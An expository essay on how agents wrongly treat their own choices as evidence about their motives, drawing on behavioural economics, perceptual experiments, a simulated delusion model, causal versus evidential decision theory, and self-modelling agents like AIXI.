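In this example, a higher shock and a higher fundamental are both reasons to go out more. Heidhues and colleagues call such problems equi-directional. They prove that in these problems, a person who misjudges his motives always behaves worse, by his own preferred standard, than if he had judged them correctly, provided the true and supposed motives would lead to different actions. A person who does more of something than he expected looks for reasons to do it, and the reasons he finds lead him to do still more. Good habits suffer in the same way when someone who exercises less than he expected concludes that he finds exercise especially unpleasant, and then exercises even less.

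They also apply the theory to prejudice. Suppose two groups of candidates are equally able, but an employer marks minority candidates down by one point while believing that he treats everybody alike. He explains his decisions by concluding that minority candidates are less able. If he gives equal weight to this general belief and to what he sees of each candidate, the belief settles two points too low, and the average disadvantage grows from one point to two. Making him aware of his bias would halve the disadvantage, even if the bias remained.

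The result changes when the shock and the fundamental push in opposite directions, as they can in decisions about timing. Suppose a man divides a task between today and tomorrow. If he is unusually busy today, he should leave more for tomorrow. But if he is usually busy, he should do more today, because tomorrow will probably be busy too. He gives tomorrow's free time only 0.7 of its proper weight, so he puts work off, but he believes he gives it full weight. Looking back at the work he postponed, he concludes that he is usually very busy, and comes to value tomorrow's free time at 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times its true value. When he next decides, he multiplies this value by 0.7, so his two mistakes cancel out exactly and he divides the work as a patient, well-informed person would.

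Multiplying by 0.7 would not fully correct his error if the value of tomorrow's free time rose with the square of how busy he usually was. He would then overestimate that value by a factor of 2.04, so after the correction he would still give it 1.43 times its proper weight and do too much of the work today.

### Payday borrowers

Economists usually test whether people understand their own impatience by asking them to predict their behaviour. The man who goes out three evenings a week would pass this test. Heidhues and colleagues call this apparent sophistication. They argue that it may explain the results of an experiment on payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday.

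*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021) surveyed borrowers at 41 shops in Indiana and analysed 1,205 valid responses. On average, borrowers thought they had a 70% chance of borrowing again within eight weeks, and 74% of those in the control group did. But those who had taken out three or fewer loans in the previous six months underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points, while more experienced borrowers were right on average. Borrowers also stated how much they would value a $100 reward for staying out of debt, which indicates how much self-control they think they lack. Allcott and colleagues concluded that experienced borrowers understand themselves fairly well.

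Heidhues and colleagues interpret the estimates differently. Inexperienced borrowers had a measured $\beta$ of 0.73 but believed it was 0.92. For experienced borrowers, both figures were 0.86. If people learned how impatient they really were, their believed $\beta$ should fall from 0.92 towards 0.73. If they misjudged their motives and came to exaggerate their need for money, it would stay at 0.92. Their predictions would become accurate, so an economist who assumed that they knew their own needs would conclude that their true $\beta$ was also 0.92. The observed 0.86 is closer to 0.92 than to 0.73. Experienced borrowers also overestimated how much the $100 reward would change their behaviour, as the theory predicts.

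This evidence is suggestive at best, since 0.86 matches neither prediction. The survey compared different people rather than following the same ones as they gained experience, and people who keep borrowing may differ from those who stop. The estimates assume that borrowers are risk-neutral, although Allcott and colleagues found them risk-averse. Allcott and colleagues also offer another explanation, that borrowers understood their impatience all along and only had to learn how hard repayment would be. Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested for apparent sophistication directly. A direct test could check whether experienced borrowers overestimate their future expenses.

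The theory also assumes that people remember their acts without bias. Bakó, Ertl and Kiss (2026) found in *Remembering past present biases* that present-biased participants recalled fewer of their earlier choices than other participants did, and they suggest that people may remember their decisions as more virtuous than they were. If the man in the example remembered going out only the 1.4 evenings a week he had expected, he would have nothing to explain and his belief about $\Theta$ would stay correct.

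### Experiments on people's use of their own judgments

Laboratory experimenters control what people see, so they can check more directly whether people treat their own judgments as evidence. Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, showed participants an array of lines. Participants judged whether the lines were tilted clockwise or anticlockwise of a marked boundary, then estimated the angle. Their estimates were too far from the boundary, on the side they had just chosen. This bias was larger when the tilt was harder to read or closer to the boundary.

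Luu and Stocker explain the bias by assuming that people treat their first judgment as a fact. Suppose the lines could be at any angle from 5 degrees anticlockwise to 15 degrees clockwise, with equal probability. The best estimate is 5 degrees clockwise. Someone who says "clockwise" and then rules out every anticlockwise angle is left with 0 to 15 degrees and estimates 7.5. They have seen no new evidence, but their probability of "clockwise" has gone from 0.75 to 1.

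In another version of the experiment, the experimenters told participants the correct direction instead of asking them to judge it. Participants then did an unrelated colour task before estimating the angle. The bias was almost the same, so participants apparently relied on their own fallible judgments about as much as on information they knew to be correct. Their estimates contradicted the stated direction in only about 4% of trials, which Luu and Stocker attribute to slips and unsteady hands.

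It was reasonable for participants to rely somewhat on their first judgment. They made it while the image was fresh, and their memory had faded by the time they estimated the angle, so the judgment could make up for details they had forgotten. But if such judgments are right 80% of the time, participants should still allow a 20% chance that the lines tilted the other way. The experiments also had only nine participants in total, one of whom knew what was being tested.

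Tests by other researchers have given more mixed results. When Zamboni and colleagues removed the boundary before participants estimated the angle, the estimates no longer fell into two clusters. Luu and Stocker reanalysed these data and found that their model still fitted better than one in which the two tasks are independent, provided that participants remembered the boundary imprecisely. Zamboni and colleagues also moved the boundary by six degrees without participants noticing, and the estimates moved with it. Those participants never stated a direction, so if Luu and Stocker are right, people can commit to a judgment without expressing it.

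Later studies tested what such a commitment changes. *Categorical judgments do not modify sensory representations in working memory* concludes that the memory of the image stays the same, which would mean the bias lies in how people interpret that memory. Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, biased people's perception in two experiments and found that their confidence followed the biased reports. People could tell how clear an image was but not how far their perception of it had been shifted, so they can't use this kind of confidence to detect a wrong judgment.

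In a larger experiment, Bruckner, Heekeren and Ostwald (*Belief states and categorical-choice biases determine reward-based learning under perceptual uncertainty*) tested whether such commitments also affect what people learn from rewards. They asked 52 participants to compare the contrast of two striped patches and then bet on a red or a blue image. In some blocks of 25 trials, red paid out 80% of the time when the left patch had the stronger contrast and 20% of the time when the right one did. In the other blocks, this rule was reversed. Participants had to learn which rule applied, although they were often unsure which patch had the stronger contrast. They judged the patches correctly 86% of the time and chose the better image 78% of the time, compared with 90% in a control task where the contrast was obvious.

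For example, suppose a participant is 60% sure that the left patch is stronger, says "left", bets on red and wins. The probability of winning is 0.56 under the first rule and 0.44 under the reverse, so she should multiply the odds on the first rule by only 1.27. If she treats "left" as certain, she multiplies them by 4. If she has forgotten how clear the contrast was but remembers her answer, the average accuracy of 86% would justify a factor of about 2.5.

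Bruckner and colleagues compared seven models of how participants learned. The best one mixed the cautious method (average weight 0.58) with the method that treats the participant's own answer as certain (0.42). The researchers suggest that participants relied partly on their answers because they couldn't keep the exact contrast in mind. This would make the bias an exaggerated version of a sensible response to forgetting. But all participants had to state a judgment, so the experiment can't show that stating it caused the bias.

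### Other explanations

People can become too attached to their choices without treating them as evidence. Jazayeri and Movshon, who ran an earlier version of the angle experiment with moving dots, proposed that the brain gives extra weight to the nerve cells that are most useful for judging the direction, and uses the same weighted signal to estimate the angle. The weighted signal would then cause both the judgment and the bias, and the judgment itself would not affect the estimate. Luu and Stocker accept that their experiments may not rule this out. They think this explanation fits poorly with how rarely people contradict themselves, because a fading memory should often move the estimate to the other side of the boundary from the judgment.

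In *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021) attribute entrenched beliefs to the approximations the brain makes when it combines evidence over time. If people interpret new evidence in light of an existing belief and then use that interpretation to update the belief, they can count the belief twice, even without making a choice.

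When choices lead to rewards, people may also weigh the results unevenly. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses between two options and sees what both would have paid. After each round, it moves its estimate $V$ of each option's value towards the payout $R$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(R - V)$$

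The learning rate $\alpha$ is higher when the result supports the choice, which happens when the chosen option does better than expected or the rejected one does worse. Earlier experiments had found this pattern in people. Let $b$ be the ratio of the higher rate to the lower one. If the learner always picks the option with the higher estimate, a false belief can persist once $b$ exceeds

$$b_{\text{crit}} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-p_-)/p_-}{(1-p_+)/p_+}}$$

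where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the chances that the better and the worse option pay out. If these are 60% and 40%, the critical ratio is 1.5. With a ratio of 4, a learner that has settled on the worse option values it at about 0.73 and the better one at about 0.27, although it sees the results of both.

Lefebvre and colleagues found that a moderate bias of this kind can increase the learner's total reward. The bias exaggerates the difference between the options, so a learner whose choices are partly random picks the worse one less often. In their simulations, the biased learner earned between 1.6% and 5.5% more than one that averaged all past results, depending on how random the choices were. With no randomness, the unbiased learner did slightly better.

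Biased weighting has no effect until a result arrives, so researchers can distinguish it from the self-confirmation error by checking whether beliefs change before then. Luu and Stocker's task gives no payout between the judgment and the estimate, so biased weighting of rewards can't explain their findings. Biased weighting and the self-confirmation error are hard to distinguish in experiments that measure beliefs only after rewards arrive.

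### A simulated agent with fixed false beliefs

*Everything is connected* (Adams, Vincent and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulation to show how an agent's habits could produce something like a delusion. The agent is based on active inference, a theory that the brain uses Bayesian inference both to perceive the world and to choose actions. In each of 250 trials, the agent tries to pick the correct one of two cards after a new advisor recommends one. The agent adopts an attitude of trust or distrust, chooses a card and learns whether it was correct.

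The agent's model of this task contains a mistake. In reality, its attitude has no effect on the advisor, but the agent's model assumes that trusting an advisor makes the advisor trustworthy and that distrust does the opposite. Its belief about the advisor's state $s$ is therefore an average over its possible policies $\pi$, weighted by how likely it thinks it is to be following each one:

$$Q(s) = \sum_\pi Q(s \mid \pi)\, Q(\pi)$$

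An agent that expects to be distrustful thus expects the advisor to be untrustworthy.

The agent also forms habits by counting how often it has adopted each attitude, whatever the results. If it starts with a count of 2 for each and then distrusts 40 advisors in a row, the counts become 42 and 2, and it expects to be distrustful 95% of the time. If it starts with a count of 600 for each, distrusting the same 40 advisors raises that expectation only to 52%. Adams and colleagues call a high starting count "habit resistance".

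These habits can be useful because they summarise feedback the agent has forgotten. In each trial, the agent settles on its attitude only after seeing the feedback, so its habits can stand in for the lost evidence, as the remembered drive did for the forgotten tip. When nearly all the advisors were trustworthy and the agent considered the feedback 90% reliable, forming habits raised its share of correct cards from 54% to 72%.

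Habit can outweigh good feedback when the agent considers the feedback less reliable. At 75% reliability, one piece of good feedback multiplies the odds that an advisor is trustworthy by 3. If habit has already lowered that probability below 25%, the feedback can't raise it above 50%. The agent therefore remains distrustful after good advice and counts this as another instance of distrust. At 90% reliability, good feedback multiplies the odds by 9, so habit would have to push the probability below 10% to have the same effect.

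In one simulation, most advisors were untrustworthy for the first 125 trials and trustworthy for the rest. An agent that considered the feedback 75% reliable misjudged the advisor in 41% of trials, but it was not very certain and had recovered by the end. Adams and colleagues then gave the agent emotional states, with distrust making anger more likely. They also gave it a slightly negative mood, which made it expect to be agitated. With these changes, it misjudged the advisor in 45% of trials and was almost certain each time.

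They ran the same task with 972 agents whose parameters varied, and counted a belief as a delusion if it was often false, usually held with over 80% confidence and rarely corrected in the next trial. By this standard, 31 agents (3.2%) became deluded, compared with 1.0% in a version without emotional states. They also gave each agent a score for how closely its beliefs resembled a delusion:

| Parameter | Correlation with the delusion score |
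|---|---|
| Reliability the agent assigns to feedback | −0.64 |
| Confidence in its own policies | 0.48 |
| Habit resistance | −0.20 |
| Strength of mood, good or bad | 0.04 |

Mood had little effect on how deluded the agents became but largely determined whether they were too trusting or too suspicious. No single parameter was enough to cause a delusion. For example, an agent that considered the feedback only 60% reliable made no false judgments if it also had high habit resistance. When Adams and colleagues reduced agents' confidence in their policies after their tenth false judgment, the number of deluded agents fell from 31 to 5. They compare this to treatment with antipsychotic drugs, which block dopamine, because some evidence links dopamine to this kind of confidence.

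Adams and colleagues also connect the model to a well-known psychological finding that people rate an option more highly after choosing it. Part of this effect may be an artefact. If someone rates two items equally and then picks one, the choice may reflect a slight preference that the ratings didn't capture, and the person would later rate that item higher even if choosing it had changed nothing. But they cite evidence that the effect also follows random choices, which reveal no preference, and that it disappears when a computer makes the choice. Their agent behaves similarly when it considers feedback unreliable. It expects its own choices to be right, so it believes the feedback "correct" more readily than "incorrect", even if it picked the card arbitrarily.

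Adams and colleagues did not fit their model to data from patients, so the simulation is not clinical evidence. They also built in the assumption that trusting people makes them trustworthy, so the results do not show whether people with delusions assume this. They consider the lowest feedback reliability in their simulations realistic only for dementia, although 75% was already low enough to produce delusions. Their account predicts that if antipsychotic drugs work by reducing confidence in one's policies, they should mainly change how patients respond to evidence about the course of action they already favour. Researchers could test this in patients.

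## Whether a choice can be evidence about its own causes: the dispute in decision theory

People who have forgotten why they did something can infer something about their reasons from what they did. Decision theorists have long argued about a harder case, in which the agent is still choosing and one of her options would be a symptom of something she cares about but can't change. They disagree about whether that should affect her choice, and some deny that she can assign a probability to what she is about to do.

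### Two ways to value an act

Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend the act with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. They differ in the probabilities they use. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set the two side by side. Let $s$ be a hidden state that may influence both the act $a$ and the outcome $e$, and let $u(e)$ be the utility of that outcome. Then

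$$V_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_e P(e \mid s, a)\,u(e)$$

$$V_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_e P(e \mid s, a)\,u(e)$$

An evidential decision theorist values each act as if she had just learned that she would do it, so the act can change her belief about the hidden state. A causal decision theorist treats the act as an intervention, which does not change that belief.

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. On the evidential formula, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If the agent initially thinks the closed box is as likely to be full as empty, the causal formula gives $500,000 for taking one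 box and $501,000 for taking both. Causal theorists take both boxes whatever the odds, because the money is already in place and the second box always adds $1,000. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one.

The smoking lesion usually makes evidential theory look worse. Imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke. One person in five has the lesion. The urge to smoke occurs in 90% of people with the lesion and 30% of those without it, and people smoke if and only if they feel the urge. Then

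$$P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{smokes}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} = 0.43$$

and the probability of a lesion in someone who doesn't smoke is 0.02/0.58, or 0.03. Suppose that having the lesion costs 10 units of utility, and that smoking is worth 1 unit to a woman who has the urge. If her beliefs don't yet take the urge into account, the two theories give her opposite advice:

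| | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 1 − 10 × 0.43 = −3.3 | −10 × 0.03 = −0.3 |
| Causal | 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1 | −10 × 0.2 = −2 |

Abstaining would be evidence that she is healthier, but it wouldn't improve her health. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how well its followers do. By that standard, each theory fails one of the two tests, because causal theorists get less money in Newcomb's problem and evidential theorists give up a harmless pleasure.

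### Before the act and after it

The woman uses the causal formula to value smoking before she chooses, not to decide what to believe afterwards. Once she has smoked, she should update on that fact as she would on any other. If she never noticed the urge, she should raise her probability of a lesion from 0.2 to 0.43. Suppose a surgeon then unexpectedly offers to remove any lesion for 3 units. The offer is worth taking if the probability exceeds 0.3, so she should accept it, although she would have been right to refuse it the day before. She can consistently smoke because smoking doesn't cause lesions, and then treat having smoked as evidence that she has one.

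Everitt and colleagues build this into their causal agent, which makes a series of choices. Its probability for the next outcome is

$$P(e_t \mid h_t, do(a_t)) = \sum_s P(s \mid h_t)\, P(e_t \mid s, h_t, a_t)$$

The history $h_t$ includes the agent's earlier acts, and $P(s \mid h_t)$ includes their likelihoods. The agent therefore intervenes on the act it is choosing but conditions on all its earlier acts. The paper says later that a causal agent doesn't consider its own actions evidence at all, but given this formula, that can be true only of actions it hasn't taken yet. The Bayesian control rule intervenes on past actions too. The two methods agree if the likelihoods are right and the history contains everything relevant that influenced the choices.

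Smoking is a symptom of the lesion only in people whose way of deciding leaves the lesion some influence. Suppose another woman enjoys smoking with or without the urge, reads about causal decision theory and resolves to smoke. She would have done so whether or not she had the lesion. The multiplier of 3 (90% divided by 30%) applies to people who follow their urges. Hers is 1, so her probability of having the lesion should stay at 0.2. If she raises it to 0.43, she makes the self-confirmation error.

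### The tickle defence

Defenders of evidential theory point out that a woman with an urge to smoke can usually feel it. Noticing this "tickle" raises her probability of a lesion to 0.43 before she does anything. Smoking then doesn't raise it further, because the urge screens off the act from the lesion. People with the urge are equally likely to smoke whether or not they have the lesion.

To compare her two options, she needs some chance of resisting. Suppose that one person in a hundred resists the urge, with or without the lesion. Her probability of a lesion is then 0.43 whichever she does. Smoking is worth −3.3 and abstaining −4.3 on both formulas, so evidential theory now also recommends smoking. The defence rests on three premises:

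1. The hidden cause influences the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires.
2. The agent knows these beliefs and desires when she decides.
3. She updates on this knowledge before she values her options.

There is a good case for these premises if the agent is ideally rational. She calculates what to do from her beliefs and desires, so a lesion that leaves them unchanged can't alter the result unless it disrupts the calculation. She must also have access to her beliefs and desires in some form to calculate with them. The last premise only requires her to use all her evidence.

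The main objection is that people can't introspect all the causes of their choices. Suppose the lesion also imperceptibly weakens self-control, so that people with the lesion give in to the urge 90% of the time and others 60%. A woman who has noticed her urge starts with odds of 3:4 that she has the lesion. Smoking raises them to 9:8, a probability of 0.53, while resisting lowers them to 3:16, or 0.16. Her act is again evidence about the lesion, so under evidential theory she should abstain. People can also be wrong about their motives, as when they underestimate their own impatience.

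A defender of evidential decision theory can answer that a woman whose self-control fails isn't choosing rationally, so a theory of rational choice needn't advise her. This may be an adequate defense of the theory as an account of ideal agents, but it doesn't change what she should believe afterwards, because an irrational act can be as strong evidence of its cause as a rational one.

### Learning from an inclination

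A causal decision theorist may need to learn about the causes of her choice before she makes it. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) discusses an example from Andy Egan in which an assassin is deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him would be worth 10, missing would be worth −10 because he would have her tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. A lesion makes the hands of 30% of people tremble, so they would miss, but 70% of them have the nerve to shoot. People without the lesion always hit their target, but only 10% of them shoot.

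With a probability of 0.3 for the lesion, shooting has a causal value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Egan objects that under causal theory she should therefore shoot, although 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion. Joyce replies that she shouldn't act on this value yet, because it doesn't take into account her observation that she now prefers to shoot. This preference makes it more likely that she will shoot and therefore that she has the lesion, which lowers the value of shooting. She should keep revising until her preferences give her no new evidence about the lesion, which happens when its probability is 0.5 and both options are worth 0.

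Joyce describes two ways the agent could revise her probabilities. If she keeps the probabilities of the lesion given each act fixed, she ends with a 0.6 probability of shooting. If she instead keeps fixed the probabilities of shooting given the lesion (0.7) and given no lesion (0.1), she ends with a 0.4 probability of shooting. Joyce leans towards the second method but has no principled argument against the first.

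Either act is then permissible, and the one she picks may still be informative. If the likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.1 still describe how she picks, shooting raises her probability of a lesion from 0.5 to 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. If she tosses a coin to choose instead, the probability stays at 0.5.

### Can a deliberating agent have probabilities for her own acts?

Joyce's assassin has a probability for shooting while she is deciding whether to shoot. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a model of a decision should contain no such probabilities. He says they would not affect the choice, because the agent picks the act she likes best however probable it is, and nobody could infer them from her choices or preferences. He also argues that bets can't reveal them. A person's degree of belief normally shows in the odds at which she will bet,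 but someone who bets on her own act can perform it and collect, so her willingness to bet depends on what she would gain and not on the odds.

The ban reaches further than acts. If $A$ is an act and $L$ is something that the act is evidence for, then

$$P(A) = \frac{P(L) - P(L \mid \text{not } A)}{P(L \mid A) - P(L \mid \text{not } A)}$$

For the smoking lesion this is (0.2 − 0.034)/(0.429 − 0.034) = 0.42, the share of people who smoke. A woman who isn't allowed to assign a probability to her own smoking therefore can't both give the lesion a probability of 0.2 and regard smoking as a symptom of it. Spohn accepts this consequence. In his view, a model that gives her an unconditional probability for the lesion already assumes that she considers it independent of her acts.

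Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, develops the betting argument. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, can have either, and can buy a bet that pays 10 if he has tea. He can buy the bet and then have tea, gaining at any price below 10, so his fair betting rate on tea is 1. If betting rates measure probabilities, he is certain that he will have tea. But then coffee is no longer a serious possibility for him, so he has only one option and nothing to deliberate about. Levi concludes that the man shouldn't assign probabilities to his options while he deliberates. He doesn't think doing so is contradictory, but he considers probabilities that can't be used to value bets "a useless epiphenomenon".

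Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, rejects the step from the bet to certainty. In a passage that Levi quotes, he argues that a man may happily take a package of bet and tea, yet refuse to pay for the bet alone because he doubts he will have the tea. Levi answers that the package is one of the man's options, and that he should believe he will carry out whatever he chooses. If he can't believe this, Levi says, he is predicting his behaviour, not deliberating about it. This answer works for tea, but it leaves out many choices that people do deliberate about, such as giving up smoking.

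Philosophers have replied in two ways to the claim that act probabilities serve no purpose. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) argues that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy, but that preventing it doesn't require banning act probabilities. Neither theory's formula includes a term for the act's own probability, so an agent can have one without using it as a reason. Joyce's assassin has a reason to want one, because her probability of shooting affects her probability of having a lesion, and hence her estimate of what a shot would do. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce also argues that a deliberating agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations. On this view, Newcomb problems are genuine decisions. Levi thinks they are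 not, because the usual analysis of them relies on unconditional probabilities for the prediction, which imply probabilities for the choice.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that the ban would leave gaps in an agent's beliefs. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote several of his examples. In one, a diner thinks in the afternoon that she has a 1/2 chance of ordering red wine that evening. Under the ban, she loses this probability when she starts to deliberate and gains a new one when she decides, and neither change follows Bayes' rule. In another, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. The ban prevents him from assigning a probability to her worrying. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers may predict a choice when the agent, who can observe her own will, may not.

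Liu and Price think these gaps are harmless. They see deliberation as a pause while the agent updates on what she will do, much as a detective who has just found new evidence may spend an afternoon with no settled probability that the butler did it. They think much of the dispute is about what to call a credence. But a prediction and a decision can be separate even when a person has both. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a thought-controlling chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He can predict the walk from what they told him, without having weighed any reasons for going.

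An agent can still learn from an act once it is over. Levi allows people to predict their own behaviour when they aren't deliberating, and Spohn's ban covers only acts that the agent has to decide on now. *The no probabilities for acts-principle* (Ledwig 2005) also defends the reading on which the ban applies to acts that can be performed now. After the decision, the smoker may treat the cigarette as evidence, but to do so she needs action likelihoods, which under Spohn's rule she can't have while she deliberates. She can get them afterwards by considering her case as an outsider would and estimating, among people with her record and motives, what share of those with the lesion would have smoked and what share of those without it. According to Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek, she could have had these likelihoods all along, in which case she only has to apply Bayes' rule. Both routes lead to the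 same belief if the likelihoods are the same.

### Should acts be independent of the past?

An alternative would let agents have probabilities for their acts but require them to treat those acts as no evidence about anything that has already happened. Even an evidential theorist would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Arif Ahmed considers and rejects this requirement in the last chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Schwarz reviews the chapter in *A dutch book against CDT?* and agrees.

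The best argument Ahmed finds for independence starts from the claim that, for someone deliberating, "What will I do?" is the same question as "What should I do?" A gambling addict's past lapses are evidence that she will gamble, but they give her no reason to. So if the two questions are the same, her lapses can't help her answer either. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention needs to be independent of her record. Schwarz doubts that the questions are the same. At the start of deliberation, the addict's record reasonably shapes what she expects to do. Even at the end, if she doesn't trust herself to be rational, she may expect to do one thing and think she should do another. He adds that a hypothesis about the past can be evidence about an act without being a reason for it. If the predictor foresaw that an agent would take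 one box, she probably will, but this gives her no incentive to do so.

Ahmed also uses a two-stage problem against causal decision theory. An agent may press a button, which costs her $1 if a reliable predictor expected her to press it and earns her $1 if he didn't. She can then bet that he was right, winning $0.50 if he was and losing $1.50 if he wasn't. When deciding whether to bet, she should treat her own past act as evidence of his prediction. Whatever she did, he probably foresaw it, so she should bet. But pressing and then betting loses $0.50 for certain. Ahmed argues that a causal theorist who thinks the predictor probably expected her to press will press and then bet, because if he did expect it, not pressing and then betting would lose $1.50.

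Schwarz replies that her belief about the prediction should change while she deliberates. As she becomes convinced she won't press, she should also become convinced that the predictor expected this. She can then leave the button alone, bet and expect to gain $0.50. He concedes that a more permissive causal theory, which allows her to settle on any stable choice, may still let her press. His solution, like Joyce's, depends on her learning from what she is inclined to do.

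### Updating on the next action or the whole policy

An evidential agent that plans several steps ahead has to decide how much of its plan to count as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define an action-evidential agent, which conditions only on its next action, and a policy-evidential agent, which conditions on its whole plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. This distinction makes no difference for causal agents, because intervening on later actions gives no evidence about the hidden state.

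*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* illustrates this with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents have it, and they lose 10 units unless they first pay a doctor 4 to cure it. Among agents that skip the doctor, 20% of the infected and all of the healthy meet a kitten. Petting it is worth 1 unit, and infected agents pet it 80% of the time, while healthy ones do so 20% of the time. Neither evidential agent would pet a kitten, because petting is a sign of infection.

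| | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of seeing the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4.3 | −4 | Sees the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | −4 | Skips the doctor |

The policy-evidential agent takes its plan not to pet kittens as a sign that it is healthy, even though it hasn't met a kitten. The figure of −3.5 depends on the technicality that the agent must pick one of two actions at the second step even if no kitten appears. The calculation gives this idle choice a probability of 1/2. Without this choice, 84% of infected agents would act consistently with the plan, mostly because they meet no kitten, compared with 80% of healthy ones. The plan would then be slight evidence of infection, and skipping the doctor would be worth −5.1.

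The agent's optimism has a more basic problem. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their agents follow fixed policies, while the agents' models of themselves give every action some probability. If an agent refuses to pet kittens because of a calculation that the parasite doesn't affect, it would refuse whether or not it was infected. Its probability of infection should stay at 0.5, and it would lose 5 units on average by skipping the doctor without petting any kittens. The petting rates of 80% and 20% would describe other agents, so by applying them to itself, the agent would make the self-confirmation error about an act it had only planned.

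### What the act adds to what the agent already knows

These arguments support one test for what an agent should believe after acting. Her act is evidence about a hypothesis only to the extent that it changes the hypothesis's probability given what she already knows, including her record, her motives and how she makes decisions. Causal and evidential theorists can both accept this test, since they disagree only about whether she should use such evidence to value an act she hasn't yet chosen.

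Screening off can be partial. In the original smoking lesion case, people smoke if and only if they have the urge. If introspection is only 80% reliable, a fifth of people with the urge don't notice it, and a fifth of those without it think they have it. Then 74% of people with the lesion think they have the urge, compared with 38% of people without the lesion.

| What the woman learns | Weight of evidence for the lesion | Probability of the lesion |
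|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.20 |
| She seems to feel an urge | 0.96 bits | 0.33 |
| She smokes | 0.62 bits | 0.43 |

Introspection left her unsure whether the urge was real, and she finds out by smoking the cigarette. If she had updated on smoking first, it would have given her the full 1.58 bits of evidence, and the feeling would then have added nothing.

In some cases, no amount of introspection would screen off the act. Schwarz's *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* describes one of Ahmed's examples, in which a woman is confident that certain deterministic laws govern the universe. She considers the hypothesis that these laws and the state of the world 10,000 years ago together entail that she will now lower her hand. If she raises it instead, the hypothesis is false, however well she knew her motives beforehand. She would learn nothing new from raising her hand only if she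 already knew that she would raise it, for instance by working it out from the ancient state and the laws.

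## Agents that model themselves as part of the world

The doctor, the gardening program and the smoker each had a short list of hypotheses that somebody had drawn up for them. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Its universal prior gives an environment $\nu$ the weight

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments start with an advantage. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and plans its actions to earn as much reward as it can expect. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of ideal learning and planning.

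AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only the observations that follow, so it never treats its own choices as evidence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. A real agent runs on hardware inside the world, where accidents can damage it and other agents may run the same program. AIXI can't consider a world that contains AIXI, because its hypotheses cover only computable environments and AIXI is incomputable (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

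An obvious remedy is to let each hypothesis describe a whole universe, including the agent. Each universe combines a self-model, which predicts the agent's actions, with an environment, which predicts its observations. The agent updates on both its actions and its observations. Whether it then makes the self-confirmation error depends on which universes it considers.

### A wrong environment with the right self-model

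Suppose a robot works a machine with two levers. Its policy pulls the left lever with probability 0.9, deciding afresh each round, and either lever pays out 70% of the time. The robot doesn't know its own policy, and it considers only two universes:

| | Probability of pulling left | Probability of a payout |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Universe 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Universe 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

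Universe 1 has the right environment and a poor self-model, and universe 2 has the reverse. In an average round, the robot's pulls and the payouts change the log-odds on universe 2 by

$$\underbrace{0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}}_{\text{pulls: } +0.37 \text{ nats}} \; + \; \underbrace{0.7 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}}_{\text{payouts: } -0.08 \text{ nats}}$$

Universe 2 gains about 0.29 nats a round, so from even odds it is typically ahead by about 300:1 after twenty rounds. If somebody then offers the robot 0.6 a round to leave the machine alone, the robot will accept because it expects the machine to pay only 0.5, and it will get 0.1 a round less than the machine would actually have paid.

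The pulls show only that the robot favours the left lever and give no information about the payouts. The robot mistakes evidence about its own preference for evidence about the payouts because each of its hypotheses ties a self-model to an environment, and both pairings are wrong.

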